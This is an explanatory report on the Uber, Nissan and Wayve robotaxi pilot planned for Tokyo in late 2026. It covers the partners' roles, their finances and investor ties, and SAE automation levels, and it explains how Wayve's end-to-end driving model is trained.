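# The Uber, Nissan and Wayve robotaxi pilot in Tokyo

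## What did Uber, Nissan and Wayve announce, and has the pilot begun?

The Tokyo robotaxi pilot is a planned trial in which passengers will book a ride through the Uber app and travel in a self-driving electric Nissan Leaf. The partners are Uber, the American ride-hailing company; Nissan, the Japanese carmaker; and Wayve, a British company founded in 2017 that develops driving software. A robotaxi carries paying passengers while software does the driving, with or without a human supervisor on board. The Tokyo cars will at first have a safety operator, a trained person behind the wheel who watches the automated system and takes over when needed.

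The companies announced the pilot on 12 March 2026 and aimed to start it in late 2026. As of 6 December 2026, there were no known reports of a first passenger ride or a postponement.

### The agreement of 12 March 2026

In March the companies signed a memorandum of understanding, a written record of what they intend to do together. Companies often sign one before negotiating the contracts that settle money, liability and delivery dates. Whether a memorandum is binding depends on its wording. Many are expressly non-binding, sometimes with exceptions for side matters such as confidentiality. The car-industry publication Just Auto describes a separate memorandum that Wayve and Uber signed with the carmaker Stellantis in June 2026 as non-binding. The partners did not say in their announcement whether the Tokyo memorandum is binding, so it seems safest to read it as a statement of intent.

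Wayve, Uber and Nissan plan to start a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo in late 2026, "subject to discussions with relevant authorities", according to the summary at the top of their joint press release. The central promise in the release is worded more loosely than most headlines suggested. The companies undertook to "begin preparations for a pilot deployment in Tokyo by late 2026", which strictly promises only preparations, and it is unclear whether the date applies to the preparations or to the pilot. In later statements, the companies applied the date to the pilot. Wayve (2026), in a press release four days afterwards, described trials "beginning in late 2026", and Uber gave much the same date in August.

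News agencies made these terms stricter or looser in their reports. *Uber plans Tokyo robotaxi trial with Nissan, Britain's Wayve* (2026), an AFP report in The Financial Express, made the plan subject to "approval" from the authorities, where the companies had written "discussions". The difference could matter because authorities can refuse approval, while discussions may end without a formal yes or no. Japanese law determines which permits a supervised trial needs. *Nissan to Launch Robotaxi Service with Uber* (2026), a Jiji Press report in The Nation Thailand, said test operations would start in the second half of the year, which would have allowed a launch in July. The companies' own phrase, late 2026, is the better measure of whether they have kept to their schedule.

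Four elements of the plan were firm from the first day:

- the car, a Nissan Leaf;
- the driving software, the Wayve AI Driver;
- the booking channel, the Uber app;
- a safety operator on board during the initial phase.

The Wayve AI Driver is an end-to-end system, meaning that one learned model, instead of separately built stages, turns sensor data into driving decisions. Wayve designed it to work without an HD map, the three-dimensional map, accurate to centimetres, that many automated cars need before they can drive in an area. If the system works as intended, it should be quicker to move from one city to the next. Uber and Wayve want robotaxi services in more than ten cities, and Tokyo was the second they confirmed, after London, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Wayve, and Nissan are bringing robotaxis to Tokyo*. The Nation Thailand reported that Nissan eventually wants to expand the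 service across Japan and overseas.

### What the companies left open

The March announcement did not give the fleet size, districts, fares, exact start date or a date for driverless service. It also did not name a taxi company, although Uber said it was choosing one. This was a major omission because under Japanese law only an authorised taxi company may run a passenger transport service.

On 13 August 2026, Uber announced that its Japanese subsidiary had signed an operational partnership agreement with Hinomaru Kotsu, a Tokyo taxi company with a 76-year history, which will manage the fleet from day to day. According to the release, experienced Hinomaru Kotsu drivers will sit behind the wheel. The Japanese trade outlet Travel Voice also reported, in *Uber Japan selects Hinomaru Taxi as an operation management*, that the company's drivers will accompany the cars as safety drivers.

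| Matter | Announcement of 12 March 2026 | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Nissan Leaf; first look at a prototype | Wayve has confirmed that the pilot will use the prototype |
| Taxi operator | Uber still choosing | Hinomaru Kotsu |
| Safety operators | Trained, employer not named | Experienced Hinomaru Kotsu drivers |
| Start | Late 2026 | Late 2026, no exact date found |
| Number of cars | Not given | No figure found |
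| Districts served | Not given | No list found |
| Fares | Not given | No fares found |
| Service without a driver | No date | "In the future", subject to regulatory approval |

The companies have not published enough for an outsider to tell how big the project is. Their statements are consistent with three cars on a fixed loop, which would be a demonstration. They are also consistent with fifty cars roaming the central wards, which would begin to resemble a taxi service and would produce evidence about the software much faster.

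A rival group has been more specific about its plans. The taxi-app company GO, the American robotaxi company Waymo and the taxi company Nihon Kotsu have been running trials in seven Tokyo wards since April 2025. News On Japan's *Japan Aims to Launch First Fully Driverless Taxis in 2027* reported in September that they expect an eventual fleet of around 100 vehicles and aim to launch a driverless commercial service during 2027. These targets may slip, but they can be checked. The only such target for the Uber, Nissan and Wayve pilot is its start date.

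The companies may have had ordinary reasons for not giving details. In March they had no operator, and the talks with the authorities could well affect where the cars are allowed to go and how many there are. By August they had an operator, but Uber still gave no numbers. Either the partners had not decided or they preferred not to commit publicly, and nothing they have published shows which.

### Why a robotaxi can still have a driver

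Companies also use the word "robotaxi" for cars with someone in the front seat. AFP noted in its report on the Tokyo plan that the level of autonomy varies between services.

Engineers commonly grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. It goes from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could).

In **Level 2** driving automation, the system steers and controls speed, but a human remains the driver and must supervise it, catching its mistakes without waiting for a warning.

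**Level 4** is driving automation in which the system does all the driving under set conditions and brings the car to safety by itself when they end. Nobody on board needs to watch the road. (At Level 3, in between, the system drives but a human must be ready to take over when it asks.)

The "set conditions" are called an **operational design domain**, which consists of the places, roads, weather and times in which an automated system is designed to drive. A car's domain might be a few city districts in daylight and light rain, or a motorway at any hour. A Level 4 car can do without a driver only inside its domain, which a company can make as small as it likes.

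Suppose a car's domain excludes heavy rain, and a downpour starts halfway through a trip. In a Level 2 car, the human should already be watching, and has to judge whether the system is still handling the rain and take the wheel if it isn't. A Level 4 car has to detect that conditions are leaving its domain and do something safe, such as pulling over at a sensible spot, without help from anyone inside. This is much harder to engineer, because the system has to recognise its own limits and have a safe way out on whatever street it is on.

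During the first phase in Tokyo, a Hinomaru Kotsu driver will be in the car to take over in such situations. The car may well be able to handle some of them alone, but the service does not depend on it. A robotaxi with a person at the wheel is not yet a driverless taxi, mainly because the person can take over when a driverless car would have to manage by itself. A smooth supervised trip is therefore evidence about the software and the driver together. The company also still has to staff every car, as it would an ordinary taxi.

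The car's hardware is meant to support driverless operation eventually, but that does not establish that the software can drive unsupervised on Tokyo's streets. The prototype uses DRIVE Hyperion, the chipmaker Nvidia's reference design for computers and sensors, which Wayve describes as made for Level 4. Nissan is also developing a version of the car with fully redundant systems, so that if one component fails, another can do its job. A driverless car needs this backup because nobody is there to catch the fault. Wayve says in the same release that deployment will move on from pilots with safety operators only "as validation continues".

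The partners' announcements don't assign an SAE level to the service itself. SAE's scale sorts systems by what their makers design them to do, so an engineer could fairly call the car a Level 4 prototype under test. A passenger, however, would see a professional driver watching the road, ready to intervene, which in everyday terms is closer to Level 2. Alex Kendall, Wayve's co-founder and chief executive, gave what is probably the most useful description for now at the March news conference. Without citing a level, he told reporters that the AI would drive and a safety operator would supervise it.

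Some other robotaxi projects also have human drivers in their cars. Waymo's test cars in Tokyo carry drivers from Nihon Kotsu. Wayve and Uber opened a supervised service in London in September 2026. Its cars are licensed as private hire vehicles, which by law must have a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Britain had created a separate legal route for driverless taxis in May, but the London service did not use it.

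### Timeline and status in December 2026

- **Early 2025.** Wayve begins testing its technology on roads in Japan. Kendall gave this date in the March announcement, without saying how far the cars had driven or how often a human had to step in.
- **12 March 2026.** Uber, Nissan and Wayve announce their memorandum of understanding.
- **16 March 2026.** Wayve and Nissan announce that they will exhibit the Leaf prototype at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, and confirm that the pilot will use it.
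- **13 August 2026.** Uber names Hinomaru Kotsu as the licensed operator and repeats the late-2026 date.
- **3 September 2026.** The London service opens to Uber passengers. Wayve (2026) calls the trips "supervised autonomous rides".
- **4 September 2026.** News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year*, drawing on the Japanese broadcaster FNN, reports that Wayve still plans to begin the Tokyo trial by the end of 2026.
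- **6 December 2026.** No launch and no delay has come to light.

The last entry is somewhat uncertain because it rests on an absence of news. No report of a start turned up in the English-language or Japanese press, though a short local notice in Japan would be easy to miss. Wayve announced the first London rides in a press release, and Uber issued one just to name a fleet operator for Tokyo, so the companies would probably announce a public launch in Tokyo too. A closed trial, with employees or invited guests as passengers, could more easily have begun unnoticed.

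The lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence about whether the pilot is delayed, because companies seldom announce that they will miss a date before it has passed. On 6 December, the partners still had a little over three weeks of 2026 left. The schedule had last been publicly restated three months earlier. The pilot was therefore still a plan, with a car, an operator and drivers assigned to it but no known date for the first ride.

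## Who does what when a passenger books a ride, and what does each company gain?

The four companies in the Tokyo pilot have announced how they will divide most of the practical work of a ride. They have published almost nothing about how they will divide the money, so their motives are less clear than their roles.

### One ride, step by step

The table lists the steps of a single trip, from leaving the depot to returning. "Announced" means that at least one of the companies has publicly said who does the step. "Inferred" means the answer is a guess based on how Uber and its partners normally work.

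| Step | Who does it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Staff charge, clean and inspect the Leaf at a depot | Hinomaru Kotsu | Announced |
| The passenger requests a ride in the app | Uber | Announced |
| The platform matches the passenger with a robotaxi | Uber | Announced |
| The platform sends an ordinary taxi if no robotaxi suits the trip | Uber and its taxi partners | Inferred |
| The car drives to the pick-up point | Wayve AI Driver, in Nissan's car | Inferred |
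| The car drives the passenger to the destination | Wayve AI Driver, in Nissan's car | Announced |
| A safety operator watches and takes over when needed | A Hinomaru Kotsu driver | Announced |
| The passenger pays | Uber, through the app | Inferred |
| The car waits, takes another request or returns to the depot | Uber and Hinomaru Kotsu together | Inferred |
| Someone deals with a complaint, a lost phone or a collision | Unknown | Not announced |

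The companies have not said whether passengers will have to ask for a robotaxi or may simply get one. In Las Vegas, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, has begun taking passengers through Uber. Riders there who request a ride in any of several regular categories may get a Zoox at no extra cost, as Singh (2026) reported in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*. If Uber does the same in Tokyo, passengers would find out they were getting a robotaxi only after the app had matched them with one. It is also unclear whether they could decline it.

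Ordinary taxis make a small pilot easier to run. Hinomaru Kotsu was already one of Uber's taxi operators when it joined the project, so Uber can offer robotaxis and ordinary taxis in the same app. A passenger whose destination lies outside the robotaxis' area could get a human-driven taxi instead. This arrangement would also let Uber choose which trips the robotaxis take. Readers of the pilot's results would want to know how Uber chose them, because a fleet that gets only easy trips will look better than one that also gets hard ones.

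During the trip, the Wayve AI Driver runs on the car's onboard computer. The safety operator, a Hinomaru Kotsu employee, can take over the driving and later hand it back to the software. The two companies therefore need shared rules on when an operator should step in and how to record each intervention. They also need to decide who trains the operators, because Wayve knows how its software behaves and Hinomaru Kotsu knows taxi work. Neither company has published such rules.

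### What Hinomaru Kotsu has agreed to do

Uber listed the work that Hinomaru Kotsu will take on under the August agreement:

- depot operations;
- vehicle cleaning;
- maintenance;
- inspections;
- charging;
- vehicle uptime, meaning the time a car is fit and available for work;
- safety operators.

Uber will contribute its matching platform and some "operational support tools", which it did not describe.

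Most of the list is ordinary taxi-garage work, which an established taxi company should be able to do well. The robotaxi adds some unfamiliar tasks. Technicians have to keep the sensors clean, because dirt can degrade what the car detects. They may also have to check the sensors' alignment after a small knock that a normal garage would ignore. The companies have not made public how they divide these repairs between Hinomaru Kotsu's mechanics, Nissan and Wayve.

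Specialist firms do the same job in other countries. Moove, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, manages robotaxi fleets for Waymo in Phoenix and Miami, according to Wamda's *Moove hits $2.1 billion valuation with $250 million Series C* (2026). It offers to own the cars as well as charge and maintain them, and in August it planned to increase its staff for autonomous vehicles from about 150 to 500 by the end of the year. Hinomaru Kotsu's task in Tokyo is similar, but it also provides a taxi licence and a driver in every car, and nobody has said that it will own the cars.

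Hinomaru Kotsu's president, Kazutaka Tomita, gave the shortage of drivers as a reason for joining and said the company wanted human-driven taxis and robotaxis to work alongside each other. In the same release, the company mentioned a surge in foreign tourism. It may also want an advantage over other taxi companies, though this is a guess. If robotaxis spread through Tokyo, a licensed operator will have to run them, and a taxi company that already knows how will be in a better position than one that doesn't. The pilot lets Hinomaru Kotsu learn how to run them without developing any driving software.

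Uber did not disclose how long the agreement lasts, how many drivers Hinomaru Kotsu will assign, how Uber will pay the company, or whether other taxi companies could join.

### Why Uber collects suppliers

Uber once tried to build the automated driver itself, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, to the American developer Aurora. Since then it has relied on outside suppliers. Uber (2025) counted 20 autonomous partners when it reported its second-quarter 2025 results. By March 2026 it had more than 25 partnerships, according to TechCrunch's *Uber, Wayve and Nissan plan to launch a robotaxi service in Tokyo*, and in mid-November Singh put the number at more than 30.

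Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, wants developers to compete on the car while Uber keeps the customer relationship, booking, dispatch and payment. A robotaxi is expensive and earns nothing when empty, so its developer needs a steady supply of passengers. Uber had 208 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2026, according to ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026). It can offer that demand to every developer without having to guess which will build the best system.

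The number of partners is a poor guide to the number of rides, however, because a company can sign a partnership years before it carries a passenger. In August, Uber had autonomous services in seven cities and planned to add eight more by the end of 2026. The fleets are small, and Tessier (2026), in *Uber : réservations en hausse, robotaxis en ligne de mire*, gave a target of 700 robotaxis on the platform by the end of the year. Uber plans to have more than 2,000 fully autonomous vehicles by the end of 2027, according to Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026). The Tokyo cars would probably not count towards that total while they carry safety operators.

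In April, S&P Global (2026) gave a much larger number, writing that Uber intended to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles by 2027. That would be more than 140 times the 2026 target, and a difference in counting seems unlikely to explain the gap. Perhaps Uber hoped to start building towards 100,000 in 2027. The November figure is newer and far more plausible.

A weakness in Uber's strategy is that a successful developer may decide it can find its own passengers. Zoox takes bookings through Uber but has kept its own app. Wayve has no ride-hailing app, so it is a safer partner in this respect. Its partnership with Uber also extends well beyond Tokyo.

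The non-binding memorandum that Uber and Wayve signed with Stellantis in June 2026 follows much the same pattern as the Tokyo plan. Stellantis, the maker of Jeep, would provide the vehicles, Wayve the software and Uber the passengers, with the aim of exploring Level 4 robotaxis "at scale". Just Auto reported that the three would work together on integration, testing, validation and deployment in Europe, North America and other regions. Uber and Wayve can evidently use the same arrangement with different carmakers, which benefits them but suits Nissan somewhat less, since it does not appear to have an exclusive role.

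### Why Wayve licenses its software

Wayve makes money, or intends to, by licensing the Wayve AI Driver to carmakers. It also gives them tools to adapt the driving to a particular vehicle or brand. In a February funding announcement, Wayve (2026) argued that partnerships let it expand with less capital than vertical integration, in which one company controls everything from the software to the service. A company that licenses software doesn't have to buy thousands of cars or rent depots in each new city.

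Wayve depends on a carmaker to fit its system and a platform to bring passengers, and either can delay a launch. It has tried to spread this risk by working with several carmakers and designing its software for a wide range of sensors and chips. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put the Wayve AI Driver in future cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*).

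These consumer cars are probably where Wayve expects most of its business. Alex Kendall, its chief executive, said in February that autonomy "will not scale through city-by-city robotaxi deployments alone". Even fifty robotaxis in Tokyo would bring in little licence revenue compared with a mass-produced car. They could still help Wayve demonstrate its technology in a difficult city and gain driving experience, since the same underlying model serves both robotaxis and driver assistance. The licence terms for the Tokyo cars are unknown. If Wayve charges per trip or per kilometre rather than per car, weak demand would reduce its revenue.

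### Why Nissan is taking part

Nissan and Wayve also have a firmer agreement than the one behind the robotaxi pilot. In 2025 they signed what Wayve calls a definitive production partnership, under which Nissan will build the Wayve AI Driver into the next generation of ProPILOT, its driver-assistance system. The first mass-produced cars with the system should go on sale in Japan and other markets from fiscal 2027 (April 2027 to March 2028). In Japan, Nissan plans to use it in the Elgrand, a large people carrier, that year.

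Wayve's first consumer cars will have "L2+" capability, a form of Level 2 in which drivers may take their hands off the wheel. Testing robotaxis with professional safety operators lets Nissan see how the software handles Japanese streets before it sells a related system to consumers. The comparison is imperfect, because an experienced taxi driver whose job is to watch the system will probably supervise it better than an ordinary car owner.

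The reassurance seems useful to Nissan. In July 2026, four months after the Tokyo announcement, its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, said his team was still closely assessing Wayve's system. He called it the "most advanced" but found it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", according to Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). His comments suggest that Nissan, though an investor in Wayve as well as a customer, had not yet satisfied itself on safety, but not that it was thinking of pulling out.

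Nissan may also have a financial reason to take part. Under Re:Nissan, the restructuring it announced in May 2025, the company plans to cut 20,000 jobs and reduce its vehicle plants from 17 to 10 by fiscal 2027. That gives it good reason to license an expensive technology instead of developing all of it alone. Nissan has not cited this as a reason for the pilot. Its chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, presented the pilot as an extension of the work on consumer cars, which fits the timing well.

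Licensing Wayve's software won't by itself set Nissan's cars apart, because Mercedes-Benz and Stellantis are also working with Wayve. Nissan's advantage would have to come from reaching the market early, from how it adapts the software, or from the car itself. A robotaxi in Tokyo would at least help people associate the technology with Nissan.

### The money that connects them

Uber and Nissan are also shareholders in Wayve. In February 2026, Wayve raised $1.2 billion in its fourth main funding round, Series D, at a valuation of $8.6 billion, including the new cash. The venture firms Eclipse and Balderton led the round with SoftBank Vision Fund 2, a fund of the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

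| Investor | Part in the Tokyo pilot | What is known about its money |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Booking platform | Already a backer; joined the 2026 round and may add $300 million |
| Nissan | Carmaker | Joined the 2026 round; amount not given |
| Nvidia | Designer of the car's computing platform | Joined the rounds of 2024 and 2026; amounts not given |
| SoftBank | None announced | Led the 2024 round and co-led the 2026 round; amounts not given |

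None of the four investors' percentage stakes is publicly known. Together, they bought at most roughly 14 percent of Wayve in February, since the whole round raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of $8.6 billion. SoftBank's total holding could be considerably larger because it also led the $1.05 billion round in 2024 (Prakash, 2024, *British Microsoft-backed self-driving startup Wayve raises $1 billion*). Nvidia said in 2025 that it was considering investing $500 million, but Kendall would not say whether its investment came close to that amount, according to *Self-driving tech startup Wayve raises $1.2B from Nvidia, Uber, and three automakers* (2026).

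Uber will pay its extra $300 million only as Wayve reaches certain milestones in deploying robotaxis. In its February headline, Wayve included this money in the $1.5 billion it said it had secured. Symcox (2026), in *AMD, Arm & Qualcomm extend Wayve's Series D beyond $1.2bn*, more cautiously called it a "potential" investment. The milestones are secret. If the start of the Tokyo pilot is one of them, Wayve has a direct financial reason to launch on time, which could influence its judgment of whether its system is ready.

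In April, Wayve raised another $60 million from the chip companies AMD and Arm and from Qualcomm's investment unit. AMD and Qualcomm compete with Nvidia, so their investment fits Wayve's aim of running its software on many kinds of hardware.

In July, Wayve's employees sold $85 million of their shares through the London Stock Exchange's new market for private companies, as Young (2026) described in *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale*. The money went to the employees, so the sale gave Wayve no new capital to spend on robotaxis. Prior (2026) reported in *Wayve Launches $85M Employee Tender Offer At $8.5B Valuation* that the price was almost the same as February's. No later funding round had come to light by early December 2026.

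By July, Claims Journal was reporting that Wayve had raised a total of $2.8 billion. The 2024 and 2026 rounds and the April extension add up to about $2.3 billion. Earlier and smaller rounds would account for part of the difference, but the total probably also includes the $300 million that Uber might pay.

Uber and Nissan have both invested in Wayve and would lose money if it failed, which makes the partnership sturdier but the companies' praise for one another less informative. Uber's chief executive, for example, calls Wayve's approach "purpose-built for scale, safety, and effectiveness", but Uber owns shares in Wayve. Nissan's investment is some evidence that it trusts Wayve's technology, because it risked its own money, but a carmaker may also invest to secure a supply of software and a say in how it develops.

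### Who holds the customers, the data and the cost of empty cars?

**The customers** will be mainly Uber's, because they will book in its app. If Uber later replaced Wayve or Nissan, passengers could keep using the same app and might barely notice the change. Hinomaru Kotsu's drivers will be the only company staff most passengers meet. That may earn the taxi company some goodwill, but this is hard to turn into bookings when another company runs the app. Uber's position is also limited in Tokyo because passengers can easily switch to GO or other taxi apps.

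**The data** are harder to assign. Uber will presumably know who travelled, where and when. The cars will record the streets, the software's decisions and each time the safety operator takes control. Wayve wants these records, and Kendall said in March that the pilot would let the company continue to learn. Nissan has a plausible claim too, because Wayve gives carmakers tools for learning from their fleets. Hinomaru Kotsu will need at least some of the records to manage its drivers and investigate accidents.

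No public document shows who owns the recordings or who may reuse them. Wayve may be most concerned about whether Uber can share driving data with its other partners, many of which compete with Wayve. Passengers may care most about whether the cars also record the cabin and how long the companies keep the footage.

Who bears the cost of empty cars depends largely on who owns them. In February, Wayve said that Uber "will own and operate the fleet" under their partnership. That described the partnership in general, and the Tokyo pilot differs because Hinomaru Kotsu will be the operator. Uber may still own the Leafs, but Nissan might lend them, since they are prototypes, or Hinomaru Kotsu might lease them.

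Who bears the loss on a quiet day depends on who owns the car and how the companies are paid. To use invented figures, if a car costs 30,000 yen a day to run and an average trip brings in 2,000 yen, it needs 15 trips to break even. A day with only nine trips leaves a loss of 12,000 yen. If Uber owns the car and pays Hinomaru Kotsu a fixed fee, Uber bears that loss. If Hinomaru Kotsu leases the car and earns a share of the fares, the taxi company bears most of it, even though Uber's platform determines how many passengers the car gets. Nissan could reduce the loss for both by lending the car for free and treating the expense as research.

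The arrangement may not matter much to the partners in a short pilot, because they are paying for experience and publicity, and a car with both an expensive computer and a professional driver is unlikely to make a profit anyway. It would matter far more in a permanent service. A taxi company that has to pay for idle cars would want a small fleet that is always busy. Uber would probably prefer a larger fleet, so that passengers wait less, especially if someone else were paying for it.

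## How does the car drive itself?

The Wayve AI Driver learned from recorded driving, whereas until recently most automated vehicles in Japan followed rules that programmers wrote. In July 2026 the government's Digital Society Promotion Council adopted *Mobility Roadmap 2026* (モビリティ・ロードマップ 2026), a policy plan that compares three designs for driving software. The comparison helps explain which problems Wayve's single model avoids and which new ones it creates.

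### Rules, modules or a single model

All driving software has to recognise what is around the car, predict how it will move, choose a path and operate the steering, motor and brakes.

In a **rule-based system**, separate modules handle these jobs. Programmers write the prediction and planning modules as explicit instructions, such as "stop at the line if the light is red". The car also relies on an HD map, which shows it in advance where the lanes, kerbs and stop lines are. The council considers such a car's behaviour relatively clear, so its safety is easier to check. But people have to survey and map every new area, and programmers can't foresee every combination of events on a busy street. A Wayve representative calls hand-coded driving "brittle" in City AM's *Wayve*. Wayve has an interest in saying so, but the council describes much the same weakness.

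A **modular learned system** keeps the separate stages but uses machine learning for prediction and planning. This saves a good deal of programming, but the car still can't operate where there is no HD map, and the map has to be kept up to date. In fiscal 2025 Japan's economy ministry completed a tool that uses data from cars on the road to find and correct outdated parts of a map, which should reduce the cost of upkeep but not eliminate it.

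Another drawback of separate stages is that errors accumulate as one module passes its results to the next, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. Information can also be lost between modules. If the recognition module reports a delivery van only as "stationary vehicle", the planning module receives no sign that the driver has just got back in.

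An **end-to-end system**, such as Wayve's, has neither separate stages nor an HD map, and the council notes that it may work with cameras alone, without radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light). A company can therefore introduce it in a new area fairly cheaply and quickly. However, engineers may struggle to work out why the model made a mistake, which is one reason a learned driver is hard to check. Training the model also takes a lot of varied driving data and powerful computers. Japan's trials have mostly been too small to supply much of that data.

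| Design | Who or what decides how to drive | HD map | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Programmers' instructions | Needed | Fairly predictable and easier to check | Slow to extend; struggles with complex traffic |
| Modular learned | Separate learned modules | Needed | Less programming by hand | Map upkeep; errors pass between modules |
| End-to-end | One learned model | Not needed | Quick to take to new areas | Needs much data; decisions are hard to explain |

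The council wants companies to build a market with the first two designs rather than wait for end-to-end driving, especially for buses and motorway trucks, which keep to fixed routes that are easy to map. Meanwhile, the government would support end-to-end development. The council hopes several thousand vehicles of each kind, modular and end-to-end, will be in service by 2030.

In practice the categories overlap. Xu and colleagues describe systems that keep recognisable stages for perception, prediction and planning but train them together towards a single goal. Engineers can then inspect intermediate results, such as whether the system detected a cyclist, while keeping the benefits of joint training. Wayve presents its system as a single model but has not published enough about its internal structure for outsiders to tell how far it uses such stages.

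### A right turn past a parked van

Suppose a Leaf has to turn right from a main road into a narrow side street in Tokyo. Cars in Japan drive on the left, so the Leaf must cross the oncoming lane. A delivery van is parked just inside the side street, leaving room for one vehicle to pass and hiding the road behind it. An oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 40 km/h, so it will reach the junction in about 5.4 seconds. The turn normally takes perhaps four seconds. But if a cyclist comes out from behind the van, the Leaf may have to stop halfway, with its rear in the path of the oncoming car.

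A rule-based car might have one rule to turn only when the gap in traffic is at least five seconds, and another to pass a parked vehicle only when the road beyond it is clear. If the gap is long enough but the car can't see past the parked vehicle, it may wait until a human takes over, unless a programmer has written a rule for that combination, such as edging forward to get a better view. The wait is frustrating, but an engineer can find the rule that caused it and change it.

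**A car with learned modules** could estimate how likely the van is to move off, or how likely it is that someone is behind it. Its planning module would then weigh the delay against the risk. This should work better than a fixed rule if the earlier modules pass on the right details. For example, the planning module could take into account a pair of feet visible under the van only if the recognition module reported them. The car would also need an HD map of the side street.

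An end-to-end car can in principle use the feet, the van's brake lights and the angle of its front wheels even if no one has listed them as relevant. If it has learned from enough careful drivers, it may let the oncoming car pass, roll forward slowly and check again. If it turns too early, there may be no single faulty line of code to correct, so engineers would have to change the training data or the training itself.

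The council lists very similar trouble spots: right turns with a poor view and parked vehicles that stick out into the road. In many of the 13 regions the government has chosen for early commercial services, staff still have to take over in these places, at station forecourts and around cyclists. Whichever design the car uses, roadside sensors could help by sending it a view of what a parked van hides.

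An outside engineer has seen Wayve's software handle a similar scene. In *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*, Dickmann (2025) describes a morning as Wayve's guest in a test car in Germany. At a sharp left turn on an old-town street, parked vehicles left barely more than one lane and a delivery van was approaching. The car slowed well in advance, kept to the right and made the turn without forcing the van to brake hard. Dickmann has more than 20 years' experience in the field and arrived sceptical, which gives his account some weight. However, it covers a single drive with no heavy rain, snow or low sun, and he notes that those conditions will be critical for a system that relies mainly on cameras.

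### From sensor readings to steering

Wayve has published few details of the current AI Driver, so parts of what follows describe how end-to-end systems usually work.

The first step is **sensor input**. According to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, seven or eight cameras, plus radar and lidar, produce tens of millions of numbers that the model has to process ten times a second. At 40 km/h, the car travels just over a metre between one round of processing and the next.

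The model then compresses these numbers into a much smaller set, its **learned representation** of the scene. Training adjusts the model until this set holds the information needed for driving, which might include the shape of the road and the movement of a cyclist. Nobody decides in advance what each number will mean.

In Wayve's research paper *GAIA-2*, Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an internal Wayve model that reduces a driving scene to a compact code capturing the road layout, other road users and the car's own motion. They could feed this code into another system to generate similar scenes. It is not known whether the Tokyo cars will use the same internal model.

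The model uses the representation to produce a **planned path**, typically a series of positions for the next few seconds with a speed at each. Russell and colleagues instead describe a path by speed and curvature. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so a bend with a radius of 10 metres has a curvature of 0.1 per metre.

Finally, **vehicle control** software converts the path into a steering angle and commands for the motor and brakes. The car follows only the first part of each path, because a new one is ready a fraction of a second later. In the Tokyo example, the model might first output a path past the van, then replace it with a stop as soon as a bicycle wheel appears.

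The car doesn't use an HD map, but it still needs a route to the passenger's destination, like the one a navigation app gives a human driver. The model has to identify the lanes and obstacles along the way itself.

Wayve has also worked on getting its models to produce explanations of their driving. *Driving Change*, a set of Wayve slides (Fabris, 2025), lists LINGO as a language model for "explainability". LINGO combines driving with language, so it can generate comments on what the car is doing, for example that it is slowing for a cyclist. These comments may help an engineer or reassure a passenger, but they are also the output of a learned model, so a sensible explanation could still differ from the actual reason the car slowed down.

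### Learning from human drivers

The simplest way to train an end-to-end driver is imitation learning, in which the model tries to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations. A basic version minimises this quantity, known as the loss:

L(θ) = (1/N) × Σᵢ ‖π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

oᵢ is what the sensors recorded at moment i, and aᵢ is what the human driver did then, such as the path they took. π is the model, θ is its set of adjustable numbers, and π_θ(oᵢ) is the path the model would have chosen. The double bars denote the distance between the two choices, and Σᵢ adds the squared distances over all N moments. Training changes θ step by step to make L smaller.

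If a human driver left one metre between the car and a parked van and the model planned 0.8 metres, the error is 0.2 metres and the squared error is 0.04. A planned gap of 0.6 metres doubles the error but adds four times as much to the loss, so training corrects large errors more strongly than small ones.

Wayve's actual training is certainly more elaborate, because this formula can favour an average of the recorded actions even when that average is a bad choice. Suppose half of the recorded drivers waited behind the van and the other half passed it at 20 km/h. The model can minimise its squared error with an output of 10 km/h, which none of the drivers did and which might be the worst option. Newer methods let a model represent several possible actions and then select one. Diffusion policies, which Xu and colleagues describe, start with random noise and refine it into a plausible path, so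 they can produce either "wait" or "pass" instead of a blend.

The formula also counts every moment equally. A child running into the road may appear in a tiny fraction of the recordings, so a model can do badly in those moments and still have a very low average loss.

A more basic difficulty is that small errors can lead to larger ones. The recordings mostly show competent drivers driving normally. If the model passes the van a little too closely, the next camera image shows a position that few of those drivers were ever in. The model was trained on fewer examples of that position, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car somewhere even less familiar. Xu and colleagues call the mismatch between training and use **covariate shift** and the resulting series of mistakes **compounding errors**.

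A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each decision while the situation is familiar, and let T be the number of decisions in a trip. If the car recovers from every mistake immediately, the expected number of mistakes is εT. In the worst case, it never recovers, and every decision after the first mistake is also wrong. A mistake at the first decision then makes T decisions wrong, a mistake at the second makes T − 1 wrong, and so on, so the expected total is roughly εT²/2 when mistakes are rare.

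At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving involves 600 decisions, so T is 600. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of mistakes is 0.06 if the car always recovers and about 18 if it never does. Real driving lies somewhere between the two, since lanes, kerbs and other visual cues give the model a chance to correct itself. A low error rate on recorded data doesn't guarantee good driving.

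One remedy is to show the model how to recover. In a method called dataset aggregation, or DAgger, the model drives, an expert demonstrates what it should have done in the situations it got into, and developers add those demonstrations to the training data. One variant uses the expert only when the risk is high. Recordings of safety operators taking over in Tokyo could serve a similar purpose, because they would show how the software got into difficulty and how a professional got out of it.

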